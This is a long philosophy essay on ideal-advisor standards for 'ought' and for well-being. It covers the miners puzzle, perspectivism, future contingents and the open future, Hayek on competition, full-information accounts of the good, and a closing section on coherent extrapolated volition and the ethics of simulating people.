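As it stands, the miners case only distinguishes people who know where the miners are from people who don't. It doesn't favor the present-information advisor over the oracle, though it may seem to. The miners are already in one of the shafts, so their location is a fact about the present. Both advisors know it, and neither would ever recommend leaving both shafts open.

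A small change to the case makes the two advisors disagree. Suppose the miners are still at the surface when the rescuers have to place the sandbags. An hour later, a device triggered by radioactive decay will send all ten down one shaft, with an objective chance of one half for each shaft, and then the flood will come. The present-information advisor cannot tell where the miners will be, so she recommends blocking neither shaft, as sensible rescuers would, whereas the oracle recommends blocking one.

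This version suits the present-information view well. If the oracle's advice determines what the rescuers ought to do, they do wrong, and know it, by taking a precaution that nobody without foreknowledge could improve on. But the view is less convincing about the miner lowest in the shaft, because following the oracle's advice would have saved him, and it is hard to see how the precaution was good for him in the end.

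### What people want from an adviser

Kolodny and MacFarlane argue that "ought" doesn't depend only on what the agent knows, though the miners case might suggest that it does. They add an adviser who knows that the miners are in the north shaft. When the rescuers say that they ought to leave both shafts open, she disagrees and says that they ought to block the north shaft. If "ought" meant "best on the rescuers' present evidence", her reply would be false, and she would know it. Kolodny and MacFarlane quote Judith Jarvis Thomson, who says that when someone asks for her moral advice, she doesn't limit herself to studying what he believes, because she thinks it is up to her "to find out what is the case".

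Some philosophers answer that the rescuers mean the evidence-relative "ought" and the adviser the fact-relative one. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the rescuers and the adviser would then be talking past each other, although they seem to disagree. Kolodny and MacFarlane also argue that two senses of "ought" would not be enough. Imagine an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but knows how the water will behave. If the rescuers leave both shafts open, the first rush of water will bring down a clay wall that seals the north shaft, and the south shaft will flood completely. If they block the south shaft, all the water will enter the north. If they block the north shaft, the sandbags will later give way, half the water will go into each shaft, and one miner will drown wherever the group is. This adviser should recommend blocking the north shaft, which guarantees nine survivors. Neither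 sense of "ought" supports this advice, because the rescuers' own evidence favours leaving both shafts open and, given all the facts, another choice would save all ten.

Good advice can therefore rest on a moderate amount of information. This gives some support to the view that complete present information is enough, since an advisor who has it is like an ordinary advisor but much better informed. But Thomson's remark also gives people a reason to want an advisor who knows more than that. Someone who asks for the facts, rather than an interpretation of the evidence she already has, would presumably want tomorrow's facts too if the advisor had them. Ordinary advisors can investigate only what is already the case, so we can't infer from their practice what to ask of an advisor who knew the future.

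Thomson's position has shifted. In an example of hers, discussed in Kiesewetter's 2018 article, Billy comes home and flips his hall light switch, as he does every night. Through a series of coincidences that nobody could have predicted, this causes a flash of electricity next door that badly burns his neighbour. Thomson held that he ought not to have flipped the switch, while T. M. Scanlon and others think it was permissible. A present-information advisor would agree with Thomson and warn Billy if the state of the wiring and the laws of nature already settled that there would be a flash, but would agree with Scanlon and let him turn on the light if the flash was a remote chance. By 2008 Thomson had come to hold, roughly, that "ought" depends only on facts that are or could be available to a human being, a limit similar to Brandt's.

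Kolodny and MacFarlane's own solution is more radical. They deny that the ordinary rule for using "if" statements, from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", is valid in every case, although it works in most everyday reasoning. It seems true that if the miners are in the north shaft, the rescuers ought to block it, and likewise for the south shaft. Since the miners are in one or the other, ordinary logic implies that there is a shaft the rescuers ought to block, which contradicts the obvious verdict that they ought to block neither.

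### Zimmerman and Kiesewetter on advice

Perspectivists hold that what a person ought to do depends on her epistemic situation, usually on her evidence. They agree with common sense about the miners, but they need to explain what a better-informed adviser is doing.

Michael Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, describes a doctor, Jill, who has to choose between three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. One drug would in fact be best, Jill believes that another would be, and her evidence favours the third. If a friend told her that she ought objectively to give one, subjectively another and prospectively the third, she would complain that this didn't tell her which drug to give. Zimmerman concludes that only one "ought" matters to a conscientious person. In his developed view, this is the sense in which she ought to choose the best bet on her evidence, given the values at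 stake.

Suppose that Jill's evidence favours a mild drug that will relieve her patient's complaint without curing it. Of two other drugs, one would cure the patient completely and the other would be fatal, but she cannot tell which is which. A colleague who knows tells her that she ought to give the cure. According to Kiesewetter's *What kind of perspectivism?* (2018), Zimmerman's original answer implied that the colleague's statement is not true when he makes it, but that he can be morally justified in making it. Kiesewetter finds this unsatisfying because people take such advice to be correct rather than a well-meant falsehood.

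Zimmerman later answers that Jill is asking what she would be obliged to do when the time came if, until then, both she and her colleague did everything they ought to do. Since the colleague ought to tell her which drug is the cure, the true answer is "give the cure". Kiesewetter replies with a case in which the colleague knows which drug is the cure but only shrugs. Jill knows that if he had behaved as he should, she would now be obliged to give one of the two dangerous drugs. On Zimmerman's reading of her question, then, the mild drug is certainly the wrong answer, yet a conscientious doctor would give it, which is the same difficulty that the miners case raised for objectivism.

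Kiesewetter's own solution, in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (2011), is that what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence she will have when she acts, not the evidence she has when she asks. By then her colleague will have told her which drug is the cure, so his advice to give it is true, partly because he speaks. If he is out of earshot, or if Jill has good reason to distrust him, she ought to give the mild drug. To allow for research, Kiesewetter refines the view so that what Jill ought to do tomorrow depends on the evidence she would have if she looked for evidence as she ought to in the meantime. If the sensible thing is to search the medical journals, and they contain nothing, she isn't obliged to give the cure merely because a phone call to a former colleague would have identified it.

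On Kiesewetter's account, then, what Lonnie-Plus, the oracle and the present-information advisor know has no effect on what the fan ought to do, because no one can ever consult them. She should act on the evidence she has at the ticket office, which includes neither the result of the match nor the condition of the goalkeeper's wrist. Requiring less than omniscience doesn't help either. Against Thomson's later position, Kiesewetter objects that a doctor who knew that *somebody* could tell the cure from the poison would have to conclude that the mild drug was wrong. The same objection applies to an "ought" based on every present fact, because the contents of the bottles are present facts, so the present-information advisor can't guide Jill any more than the oracle can.

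### What each side concedes

Objectivists usually concede that others could blame Jill for trying for a cure, but they deny that this settles what she ought to do. Kiesewetter answers that this leaves Jill without guidance. Worse, he argues, rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do, so a rational objectivist who knows that the mild drug is wrong would have to gamble with her patient's life. An objectivist can reply that conscientious people avoid acts they know to be wrong only because they can normally identify a permissible one, and that when they can't, they may knowingly choose a wrong act for fear of doing something much worse. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on Zimmerman's later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, suggests this reply. It keeps "ought" as a standard but gives up the claim that "ought" always guides a conscientious person. Philip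 Fox goes further than Kiesewetter and argues that if objectivism were true, no normative theory could ever correctly guide action. *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* argues instead that objectivists can accept what is right in the demand for guidance.

Even knowledge of the standard may not be enough to act on. *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* presents a new version of the miners puzzle. Given all the facts, the rescuers ought to block the shaft that the miners are in. Blocking that shaft involves blocking a shaft, so if people ought to do whatever is involved in doing what they ought, the rescuers ought to block a shaft. They can work this out without knowing where the miners are, but they had better not act on it. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) replies that whether the rescuers objectively ought to block a shaft depends on which one they *would* block. If they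 would choose the wrong one, no benevolent omniscient advisor would tell them simply to "block a shaft". She might tell them to block the north shaft, but that is different advice and would change what they did. If this is right, an ideal advisor has to know how the person would carry out a vaguer recommendation, as well as which act is best.

If what Jill ought to do depends on her evidence when she acts, as perspectivists hold, it is puzzling how a colleague who shares information helps her answer her question, since she could have answered it correctly, though differently, without him. Kiesewetter concedes that the colleague isn't literally helping her find out what she ought to do. He is helping her cure her patient, which she also cares about. The objective good therefore remains an ideal people pursue when they deliberate, even though it doesn't directly settle what they ought to do.

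Kiesewetter compares this ideal with truth. Someone who knows that a fair coin has landed, but not how, should believe neither that it landed heads nor that it landed tails, although one of these beliefs would be true. She respects the truth by following her evidence. The comparison fits the original miners, who are already in one of the shafts, but it fits the miners at the surface less easily, because their case is like a coin still in the air. Unless there is already a truth about how the coin will land, even someone who cares about the truth can aim at nothing more than the chances.

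## The view that there are not yet facts about the future to know

If the future is open, there is not yet a truth about how a coin in the air will land or who will win the final. An advisor could then know every truth the day before the final and still be unable to name the champion. This would not make her ignorant, because there would be no fact yet about who will win, just as there is no largest prime number for a mathematician to name.

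Todd (2021) points out in *The Open Future* that such an advisor would know the future differently from the past. If she doesn't remember a match yesterday, there was no match, because she remembers everything that happened. But if she doesn't expect B to win tomorrow, she doesn't necessarily expect B not to win, because she may have no expectation either way.

This view undercuts the main argument for temporal omniscience, which was that an advisor who doesn't know every consequence may recommend a disaster. If it was a matter of chance whether the runaway's bus would crash, an advisor who recommended the journey did not overlook the accident, because when she spoke there was not yet a fact about whether it would happen.

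### The sea battle

When two statements contradict each other, one is normally true and the other false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Future Contingents* (2006), Aristotle asked in chapter 9 of *On Interpretation* whether this also holds for statements about single future events that are neither necessary nor impossible. His example was a sea battle tomorrow.

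The reason for doubt is an argument for fatalism, the view that nobody can prevent anything that is going to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* gives a version that medieval logicians discussed. Applied to the eve of the final, it goes as follows.

1. Either A will win tomorrow or B will win tomorrow.
2. If something is true about the past, nobody can now prevent it from being true.
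3. If B will win tomorrow, then it was true yesterday that B would win two days later.
4. So if B will win tomorrow, nobody can now prevent it from having been true yesterday that B would win two days later.
5. If nobody can prevent that, nobody can prevent B from winning tomorrow.
6. The same reasoning applies to A.
7. So one of the teams is going to win, and nobody can now prevent it.

The argument has no premise about the laws of nature or the condition of the players. If it is sound, A's 60 percent chance is an illusion, because one result is already inevitable and the other impossible.

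Around 1380, the logician Richard of Lavenham listed four responses to the argument. One can accept the conclusion, deny that whatever happens was always going to happen, deny that either A will win or B will win, or deny that every truth about the past is beyond anyone's control. Lavenham took Aristotle to hold that statements such as "B will win" are neither true nor false. Lavenham himself followed William of Ockham in rejecting the premise about the past. "Yesterday it was true that B would win two days later" has the form of a statement about yesterday, but its truth depends on what happens tomorrow. Philosophers now call this a soft fact about the past, whereas yesterday's rain is a hard fact. On this view, a coach can still change the result without undoing anything that has already happened.

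Critics reply that if the prediction was true yesterday, something must have made it true then, and that would be a hard fact.

### "B will win" on the eve of the match

In the 1920s and 1930s, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave statements like "B will win" a third truth value, "undetermined". In his logic, the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts, so "A will win or B will win" is undetermined too, even though the final must have a winner. Arthur Prior pointed out that changing the rule for "or" wouldn't help. To adapt an example from MacFarlane's *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*, suppose that "B will win" and "It will snow on Sunday" are both undetermined. Any rule based only on truth values must give "B will win or it will not snow on Sunday" the same value as "B will win or B will not win", even though only the first could turn out false.

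Richmond Thomason's 1970 theory avoids this result. He counts a statement as true if it is true on every branch of the tree of possible futures, false if it is false on every branch, and otherwise neither. "B will win" is then neither true nor false, but "A will win or B will win" is true because on every branch one of them wins. A drawback is that an "or" statement can be true although neither of its parts is. Todd also objects that the reasoning assumes that one of the branches is the actual future and that the only thing indeterminate is which one. If nothing existed but a red ball and an orange ball, they would be the only candidates for President of the United States, but neither would be President. Similarly, the branches may be the only candidates for the actual future although none of them is the actual future yet.

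Prior favoured a view he called Peircean, after the philosopher C. S. Peirce, on which "B will win" means that B wins on every possible future. If either team could still win, "A will win" and "B will win" are both false. "A will win or B will win" is then false too, because it joins two false statements, although it is true that tomorrow one team or the other will win. The Peircean view also has trouble with ordinary predictions, because someone who says that it will be sunny in London tomorrow means more than that sunshine is possible and less than that it is inevitable.

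Todd agrees with Prior that both predictions are false, but he argues that this is because no branch is the actual future, not because "will" contains a hidden "inevitably". In *Future Contingents are all False! On Behalf of a Russellian Open Future*, he compares this with a dispute about the sentence "The present King of France is bald". P. F. Strawson thought it was neither true nor false, since France has no king, while Bertrand Russell thought it was false.

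Todd therefore has to distinguish "It is not the case that B will win", which he counts as true, from "B will not win", which he counts as false. Most people hear no difference. He compares this to "I don't want to go to your party", which normally conveys a wish to stay away, although an undecided person could say it truthfully. He thinks we miss the distinction with "will" because we ordinarily assume there is one actual future. People who had given up that assumption would want to know whether a forecaster meant only that it isn't going to rain, as things stand, or that it is going to stay dry. In the first case, they would pack umbrellas.

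Ockhamists hold that one of the possible futures is the actual one, so "B will win" is true on the eve of the match if B goes on to win. Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green, who oppose the idea, call this future a "thin red line" through the tree of possibilities. MacFarlane objects that there is no real indeterminism if there is such a line. If the other branches are not going to come about, he argues, they are possible only in the sense that we don't know which branch is the red one. An Ockhamist can answer that indeterminism requires only that the present and the laws of nature leave the result unsettled. After the match, we can say that A lost but had a 60 percent chance of winning. It is hard to see why "A is going to lose" should rule out that chance when "A lost" does not.

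The four treatments give these results on the eve of a final that B goes on to win.

| View | "B will win" | "A will win or B will win" |
|---|---|---|
| Third truth value (Łukasiewicz) | undetermined | undetermined |
| Agreement of all possible futures (Thomason) | neither true nor false | true |
| Falsity unless settled (Prior, Todd) | false | false |
| Truth by the actual future (Ockham) | true | true |

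*Postsemantic Peirceanism* (Iacona and Iaquinto 2023) proposes a variant of the view that such predictions are all false. The variant counts a whole statement as true only if it holds in every possible future, instead of building that requirement into the word "will". "B will win" still fails this test, but "A will win or B will win" passes.

They also hope to solve a problem about confidence. If the fan knows that "A will win" is false, she should presumably have no confidence in it, even though A has a 60 percent chance. Todd accepts this, although it conflicts with Lewis's principle that confidence should match chance, at least if "A will win" is the statement that has the 60 percent chance. The fan can still value her ticket, but she has to weight the payoffs by the chances of the two results, not by her confidence in the two predictions. Prior also worried that a bookmaker could refuse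 to pay because the prediction was not true when the customer bet. Todd replies that betting doesn't presuppose that any prediction is already true. A bookmaker who promises 100 if A wins can owe the money once A has won.

### "You were right"

After the final, people will tell a forecaster who picked B that she was right. MacFarlane gives a similar example, in which Jake predicts a sea battle for the next day. When the battle comes, Sally tells him that his assertion turned out to be true. Her reasoning is hard to fault. Jake asserted that there would be a battle that day, and there is one, so his assertion was true. If this reasoning is right, "B will win" was already true on the eve of the final, and an advisor who didn't know it was not omniscient.

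Prior and Todd reject the principle behind this reasoning, that whatever happens was going to happen. Prior held that if something is the work of a free agent, it "wasn't going to be the case until that agent decided that it was". Someone who agrees can still congratulate the forecaster because her prediction has come true, even if it wasn't true when she made it.

MacFarlane tries to keep both intuitions. The truth of "I am cold" depends on who says it and when, and he adds that the truth of a prediction can also depend on when someone assesses it. On his view, only the branches that pass through both the moment of the prediction and the moment of assessment matter. On the eve of the final, A wins on some of these branches and B wins on others, so "B will win" is neither true nor false. Once B has won, only branches with that result remain, and the same prediction counts as true.

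On this view, an advisor who knows only the odds is not missing any truth if we assess her on the eve of the final, but she was missing one if we assess her the next day. Whether she was fully informed seems to depend on when we ask, which is awkward for a theory that uses her advice as a fixed standard.

Todd and Rabern, in *Future Contingents and the Logic of Temporal Omniscience*, raise a related problem for MacFarlane and Thomason. They imagine a being who believes something if and only if it is the case. On the eve of the final, it isn't true that B will win, so it isn't true that she believes B will win. A day later, according to MacFarlane and Thomason, it is true that B was going to win, so it must also be true that she believed it the day before. Her past state of mind would have to change. Later events can affect whether an old belief was correct, because correctness is a relation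 between the belief and the world, but they cannot affect whether she had the belief.

Todd and Rabern argue that other definitions of omniscience have problems too. As Deflorio and Frigerio (2023) point out, their argument is indirect. It tries to show that the open future and the principle that whatever happens was going to happen together exclude an omniscient being who exists in time, not that the two contradict each other. MacFarlane has replied, and *Future Contingents, Openness, and the Possibility of Omniscience* defends the argument against him. An ideal advisor who gives advice before the event exists in time. If Todd and Rabern are right, anyone who wants her to be omniscient must therefore choose between saying that there was nothing yet for her to know and saying that B was going to win all along.

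### Future events as real as past ones

Todd's case for the open future starts by asking what could make "B will win" true if the present and the laws of nature do not settle the result. Eternalists believe that past, present and future things all exist, so if there will be an outpost on Mars in a thousand years, it is as real as the pyramids. On their view, B's victory tomorrow makes "B will win" true, just as B's victory last year makes "B won" true.

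Todd assumes without defence that eternalism is false. He favours presentism, the view that only present things exist, though his argument also works if the past exists and the future doesn't. His argument for an open future therefore needs two controversial premises, that some events are undetermined and that future events are not yet real.

Eternalists often appeal to physics. According to special relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events are happening now, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one observer's answer. Anyone who says that reality extends only as far as the present therefore has to explain whose present they mean. This is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't refute every form of the open future, since Belnap developed a version of branching that allows for relativity. A weaker argument comes from ordinary speech. The Internet Encyclopedia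 of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* observes that we are inclined to think of future events as real because we ask questions and make assertions about them. But people also ask about matches that the organisers later cancel, so asking about a future event doesn't show that it is real.

Eternalists can still believe in objective chance. Lewis used the picture of a tree to explain chance, but later denied that worlds literally branch. On his view, each speaker lives in one world with one future, and other worlds may match hers exactly until now and then diverge. MacFarlane reports that Lewis thought we must either reject branching or accept that our talk about the future is fundamentally confused.

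Eternalism also helps make sense of the oracle, because foreknowledge in Gallow's sense requires future events to cause present beliefs, and it is hard to see how they could if they were not real. But even if B's victory is already there to foresee, that does not settle whether an ideal advisor has to foresee it.

### Matches that nobody plays

An advisor comparing options needs to know the result of each. Suppose A's injured goalkeeper plays and A loses. Would A have won with the reserve, if that match too would have been a matter of chance?

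The Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina (1535–1600) believed that God knows the answers to similar questions about free choices. In his view, God knows that Peter could either betray Christ or not in certain circumstances, and also knows which he *would* freely do. Molina called the latter "middle knowledge" because it lies between knowledge of what is possible and knowledge of what will happen. An advisor with similar knowledge of chance events could tell the coach how the final would go with each goalkeeper.

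Critics object that nothing makes such statements true. This objection is harder to answer than the one about "B will win", because an eternalist can say that tomorrow's match makes that statement true, but the match with the reserve goalkeeper does not exist at any time. The present and the laws of nature don't settle its result either, because it would have been a matter of chance. A defender of middle knowledge has to say that A would have won, or would have lost, and that nothing explains this fact.

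Ockhamists face the same problem if they want to say what would have happened. Belnap and Green argue that one red line through the actual future is not enough. People say that a coin will land heads but could land tails, and that if it did, it would land tails again on the next toss. Making sense of this requires a red line from every possible moment, including those that never come about. Belnap and Green originally argued that such lines would leave the tree with no branches, because every moment would have to share its line with all the moments after it. Belnap later accepted a weaker requirement, under which a moment shares its line only with later moments on that line. This makes the idea consistent, but the critics can still ask what fixes the lines through moments that never occur.

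Philosophers disagree about counterfactuals in much the same way as they disagree about predictions. Robert Stalnaker and Lewis both ask, roughly, what happens in the possible worlds that are most like ours except that the reserve goalkeeper plays. They differ over cases where A wins in some of these worlds and loses in others, and all are equally close to ours. Stalnaker says that one world is the closest but that it is indeterminate which, so "A would have won or A would have lost" is true, though neither half is definitely true. Lewis says that the worlds are tied and both halves are false. Todd treats Lewis's verdict as a close parallel to his own claim that "A will win" and "B will win" are both false on the eve of the match.

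Alan Hájek argues that, if chance is widespread, most ordinary counterfactuals are false. Suppose quantum physics gives a cup a minute chance of flying sideways when someone lets go of it. Then if someone let go of the cup, it might not fall, and Hájek thinks this is incompatible with the claim that it would fall. By the same reasoning, "If Lonnie drank the milk, he would feel worse" is false, although it is true that he would very probably feel worse. Some philosophers answer that "might" here expresses only our own uncertainty, or that everyday speakers properly ignore such remote possibilities.

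Even if Hájek is right, advisors can give advice without the counterfactuals he rejects. Lonnie-Plus can recommend water because it gives Lonnie a much better chance of recovery than milk does, and the coach's advisor can compare what A's chances would be with each goalkeeper. An advisor with complete present information knows these chances. If the future is open and there are no facts about unplayed matches, an omniscient advisor knows nothing more that would help.

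An advisor who knows the actual future but has no middle knowledge poses a problem. Suppose that A has a 60 percent chance of winning with the injured goalkeeper and a 10 percent chance with the reserve. The coach chooses the injured goalkeeper, and A loses. If the standard uses the actual result for the option he took and the chances for the option he rejected, it compares a certain defeat with a 10 percent chance of victory. It then implies that he ought to have played the reserve, even though the injured goalkeeper was the much better bet and there may be no fact that A would have won with the reserve. If there is a fact about how A would have done with the reserve, and the two results are independent, there is a 90 percent chance that A would have lost with her too.

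## The view that some knowledge is produced only by the process itself

A's coach could find out how the team would do with the reserve goalkeeper by playing her. A fourth view about ideal advisors holds that some knowledge can be gained only in this way. It does not exist until a contest, a market or a life has run its course, so an advisor cannot have it beforehand, however well she reasons. This view does not imply that the future is open. There may already be a truth about who will win the final, or about how a certain life would feel from the inside, even if nobody can know it unless the match is played or the life is lived.

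The oracle may look like a counterexample, but she needs the process too. She has seen B win because the final takes place.

### Hayek on contests and markets

The best-known version of this view comes from a 1968 lecture by the economist Friedrich Hayek (2002). He said that it would be "patently absurd" to hold a sporting contest, an examination, or a competition for a government contract or poetry prize if we knew in advance who would win. He argued that people use competition because they don't know the facts that determine how the competitors will act, and that competing reveals facts that would otherwise "remain unknown or at least would not be used".

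This remark is exaggerated when applied to football, because many people play for exercise or company, and a fan can enjoy a recording of a match whose result she knows. It is fairer when applied to contests that people hold to find something out.

Whether the final reveals a fact that already existed depends on the question. Suppose people want to know which team is better, and A is better in the sense that it has a 60 percent chance of winning. This is already a fact before kick-off, and the present-information advisor knows it without any match. One match is a poor way to discover it, because the worse team wins four times in ten. Even a best-of-seven series at the same odds would go to the worse team about 29 percent of the time. But if people want to know who the champion is, the final doesn't reveal an existing fact, because B becomes champion by winning it.

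Hayek's phrase "or at least would not be used" marks a similar division. In *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, Witt (2013) distinguishes Hayek's claim that competition uses knowledge scattered across society from his claim that it leads to new knowledge as firms try to outdo each other.

The scattered knowledge includes much that its owners could not write down. A trader may have a knack for spotting a certain kind of opportunity, which she can use only once prices tell her what other people want and how urgently. Hayek argues that she could not recite this knowledge or report it to a government office. But it is still a fact about the present that she would spot the opportunity if the price rose, so a present-information advisor knows it by definition. Hayek more or less grants this. He says that an economy could produce more than the market does if someone could gather all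 the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire and enter it into a computer. A mind with full information, he adds, could choose any attainable combination of goods and distribute them as it saw fit. But he argues that no known procedure gives people such a mind, so it is unfair to judge the market against one. This is a strong argument against relying on central planners as guides, but not against using a fully informed advisor as a standard.

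The claim about new knowledge is a more serious challenge. According to Hayek, part of what people have to discover through competition is which things are goods and how scarce they are, whereas economists often start from a given stock of scarce goods. Among his own examples of contests, an examination mostly reveals what the candidates already know, but a poetry prize may lead someone to write a poem that would not otherwise have existed. A complete record of the world on the day the organisers announced the prize would not contain that poem.

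The present-information advisor might still be able to predict the poem, even though it is new. The answer to a long multiplication follows from the numbers even if nobody has worked it out yet. If the poet's present state, her surroundings and the laws of nature together fixed what she would write, an advisor who reasoned perfectly could derive the poem, and would in effect have composed it first. Anyone who thinks the advisor couldn't predict the poem needs a further premise, such as that chance affects what the poet writes, or that no calculation could reach the poem in essentially fewer steps than she takes.

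Hayek also admits that his theory is hard to test. To check whether competition had found all the relevant facts, an observer would have to know them already, which would make the competition of little interest. Observers can check only whether societies that use competition discover more than others do. He thinks history clearly shows that they do, but a comparison of whole societies can't show that competition was the only way to learn any particular fact.

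An advisor could recommend holding a contest without knowing its result. She might tell a city to put its bus routes out to tender without knowing which company would offer the best service. This advice is useful, but it leaves the standard incomplete, because "whichever company the tender picks" does not yet identify the best company.

### Living every life

People who choose between careers, or decide whether to have children, seem to need knowledge they could get only by living the life in question. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) begins with easier cases. A thirsty man loses his desire for a drink when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged changes her mind when she learns that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher who wants to become a lifeguard is less keen once he learns that lifeguards earn even less than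 philosophers. In each case one new fact improves the person's desires. But the philosopher might also want to know what it is like to spend thirty years on a beach, and he can't learn that from salary figures.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes an imagined "birds-eye point of view" from which a person would be fully informed about all her possible lives, including how things look from inside each one. An ideal advisor would advise her from this point of view.

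Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that nobody could occupy such a position. He thinks that a person can't evaluate some lives without having experienced them, and that experiencing one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. He therefore considers two ways an advisor might gather all the experiences she needs.

In the serial version, the advisor lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, illustrates the problem with John F. Kennedy's assassination. If many of a person's possible lives include 1963, the news will shock the advisor in the first of them. In the rest she will know that it is coming, so she won't learn how it would strike the person living that life. The problem is worse for lives that depend on ignorance. A farmer who has never left her valley may be content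 partly because she can't imagine anything else, and an advisor who remembers a career as a concert pianist can't discover what that contentment is like. The advisor's impressions would also depend on the order of the lives, and just ten lives can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

In the amnesia version, she forgets each life before she starts the next, so she experiences the farmer's life as the farmer would. All the memories come back at the end, when she has to compare the lives. But remembering the farmer's contentment alongside a concert career and a thousand other lives is very different from being content in the valley. She now has an outlook that she did not have during any of the lives, and Sobel doubts that she could judge them fairly from it. He adds that the sudden return of so many memories might drive her mad. A defender could stipulate that she stays sane, but a mind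 that could go through all this unharmed might be too unlike the person's own to be a standard for that person's good.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's general diagnosis that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. If so, more information can improve an advisor's view of a life but also take away what she needs to appreciate it.

### Advisors with no character of their own

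Rosati's objection concerns the advisor's personality more than her memory. As Norlin explains it, choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy because eating either one leaves a person's tastes unchanged. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is different, since each involves developing or stifling certain sensibilities. A normal person needs a certain character to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be such a chameleon that she would have no personality on which to base a preference.

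Rosati also doubts that people would have reason to listen to such an advisor. Suppose a man habitually tells his friends about their faults. His advisor needs empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, but the man himself may lack empathy, and he may not care what a more empathetic version of himself wants. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants him to order chocolate pie.

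Loeb's worry is psychological. A human being would need many lifetimes to learn enough, and if the laws of human psychology rule that out, it is hard to say what someone who had learned enough would want.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises the problem for the person who has to choose. Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Paul's examples include having a first child and, as an imaginary case, becoming a vampire. A woman deciding whether to have a child cannot compare how the two lives would feel, because she can't yet imagine one of them and her preferences would change if she lived it. Suppose an oracle tells her that she will be a delighted mother, and she also knows that she would have been equally delighted without children but with different preferences. She is no longer uncertain about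 how she will feel, but she still has to decide which set of preferences to go by, which is the hard part of the decision.

### Judging a life without having lived it

Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an ideal advisor leads to vexing problems, not that such an advisor is impossible. He points out that her arguments apply only to advisors who know everything about a person's options. If "fully informed" means knowing everything that the person herself is capable of knowing, the theory might survive. Rosati refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available. Like Brandt's test, this requires far less of the advisor, but it leaves out anything the person could never grasp about what is good or bad in a life.

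Another reply is that an advisor can judge a life without having lived it. Someone addicted to heroin may sincerely think that heroin is the best thing in her life. Her advisor should know that the drug would make her think so, but sharing the addiction, even briefly, might make the advisor's judgement worse. Kawall similarly remarks that we can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation. Sobel can answer that predicting a reaction is not the same as knowing how good the experience is. An advisor could know that the farmer would rate her life at eight out of ten without knowing whether her eight is better than the pianist's seven.

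An advisor who has to know what an experience is like might not need to have had it. A person who has eaten a durian knows the taste because eating it changed her brain. If a surgeon could make the same change directly, she would know the taste without having eaten the fruit. This depends on a disputed view of the mind, but Campbell allows that knowledge of what an experience is like may be physical information represented in a special way. If that is right, living through something is merely how people usually acquire such knowledge. An advisor who acquired it some other way would still need a single point of view from which to weigh it all, so Rosati's objection would remain.

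Campbell tries to avoid that objection by asking an easier question. His advisor judges only how satisfying each life feels from the inside, not which life she wants for the person. She enters the lives as often as she likes, with amnesia while she is in them, and compares them in pairs. A win scores two points, a tie one and a loss none. She needs the scores because she can miss small differences. Suppose she can't tell whether X or Y is more satisfying, or whether Y or Z is, but can tell that X is more satisfying than Z. X then scores three points, Y two and Z one. As long as the smallest difference she can notice is the same for every pair, this method will never rank a less satisfying life above a more satisfying one.

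Campbell expects different advisors to agree, since how satisfying a life feels is a fact about that life. He compares this to ranking 31 flavours of ice cream. A real taster's memory fades and her appetite shrinks as she goes along. But if she could relive each mouthful, she could produce a reliable ranking, and so could anyone else who had the same experiences. Agreement would also answer Sobel's "too many voices" objection. If the advisor is a perfected version of Susan, it matters whether we perfect Susan at 5, 20 or 50, because the three might recommend different lives, but they should still agree about how satisfying each life feels.

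The narrower question can lead to unwelcome advice. Campbell notes that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, which few people would want an advisor to recommend. His method also assumes that the advisor can recall exactly how each moment felt, whatever she has lived through since. Sobel's objection to the amnesia version was that the advisor might not be able to use such memories fairly.

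### An advisor as evidence

Campbell says that a ranking of lives by satisfaction would exist even if no advisor could draw it up. His advisor is a way of finding out the ranking and does not determine it. A defender of ideal advisors could say the same about a person's good in general. An advisor who is only evidence of what is good can make mistakes or leave some lives out and still be worth consulting, as a doctor can.

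Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for artificial intelligence, coherent extrapolated volition (2004), gives advice this more modest role. Roughly, an AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and use the answer to decide what to aim for. One way to apply the idea to a single person is to use a model from Nick Bostrom. The system would follow many versions of her, starting at different ages and developing in different ways, and let some of them vote and trade as members of a parliament. No version would have to live more than one life, so none would need amnesia. The versions at 20 and at 50 could also bargain over their disagreements.

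The members of this parliament would still know little about each other's lives and might misjudge them. Somebody would also have to choose the members, and a random selection would give the mad a majority if most of the person's possible lives ended in madness. These faults would disqualify the parliament as a standard, though it might still be acceptable as a guide.

Treating the advisor as evidence also has a drawback, because evidence has to be evidence of something. Campbell can say that his advisor is trying to detect satisfaction, but someone who turns to the advisor because she has no other account of a person's good can't say what would make the parliament's vote accurate.

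### People inside the calculation

Predicting a life in great detail might also wrong someone. To find out how a lonely life would feel, a system might have to model someone who reacts to loneliness exactly as the real person would. If the model is faithful enough to be a person, that person is really lonely, and switching the model off afterwards may amount to killing her. Comparing a thousand careers might mean creating a thousand such people. Iain M. Banks calls this the Simming Problem in his novel *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). Most civilizations in the book either avoid simulating anyone in such detail or do so only if they are prepared to leave the simulation running indefinitely.

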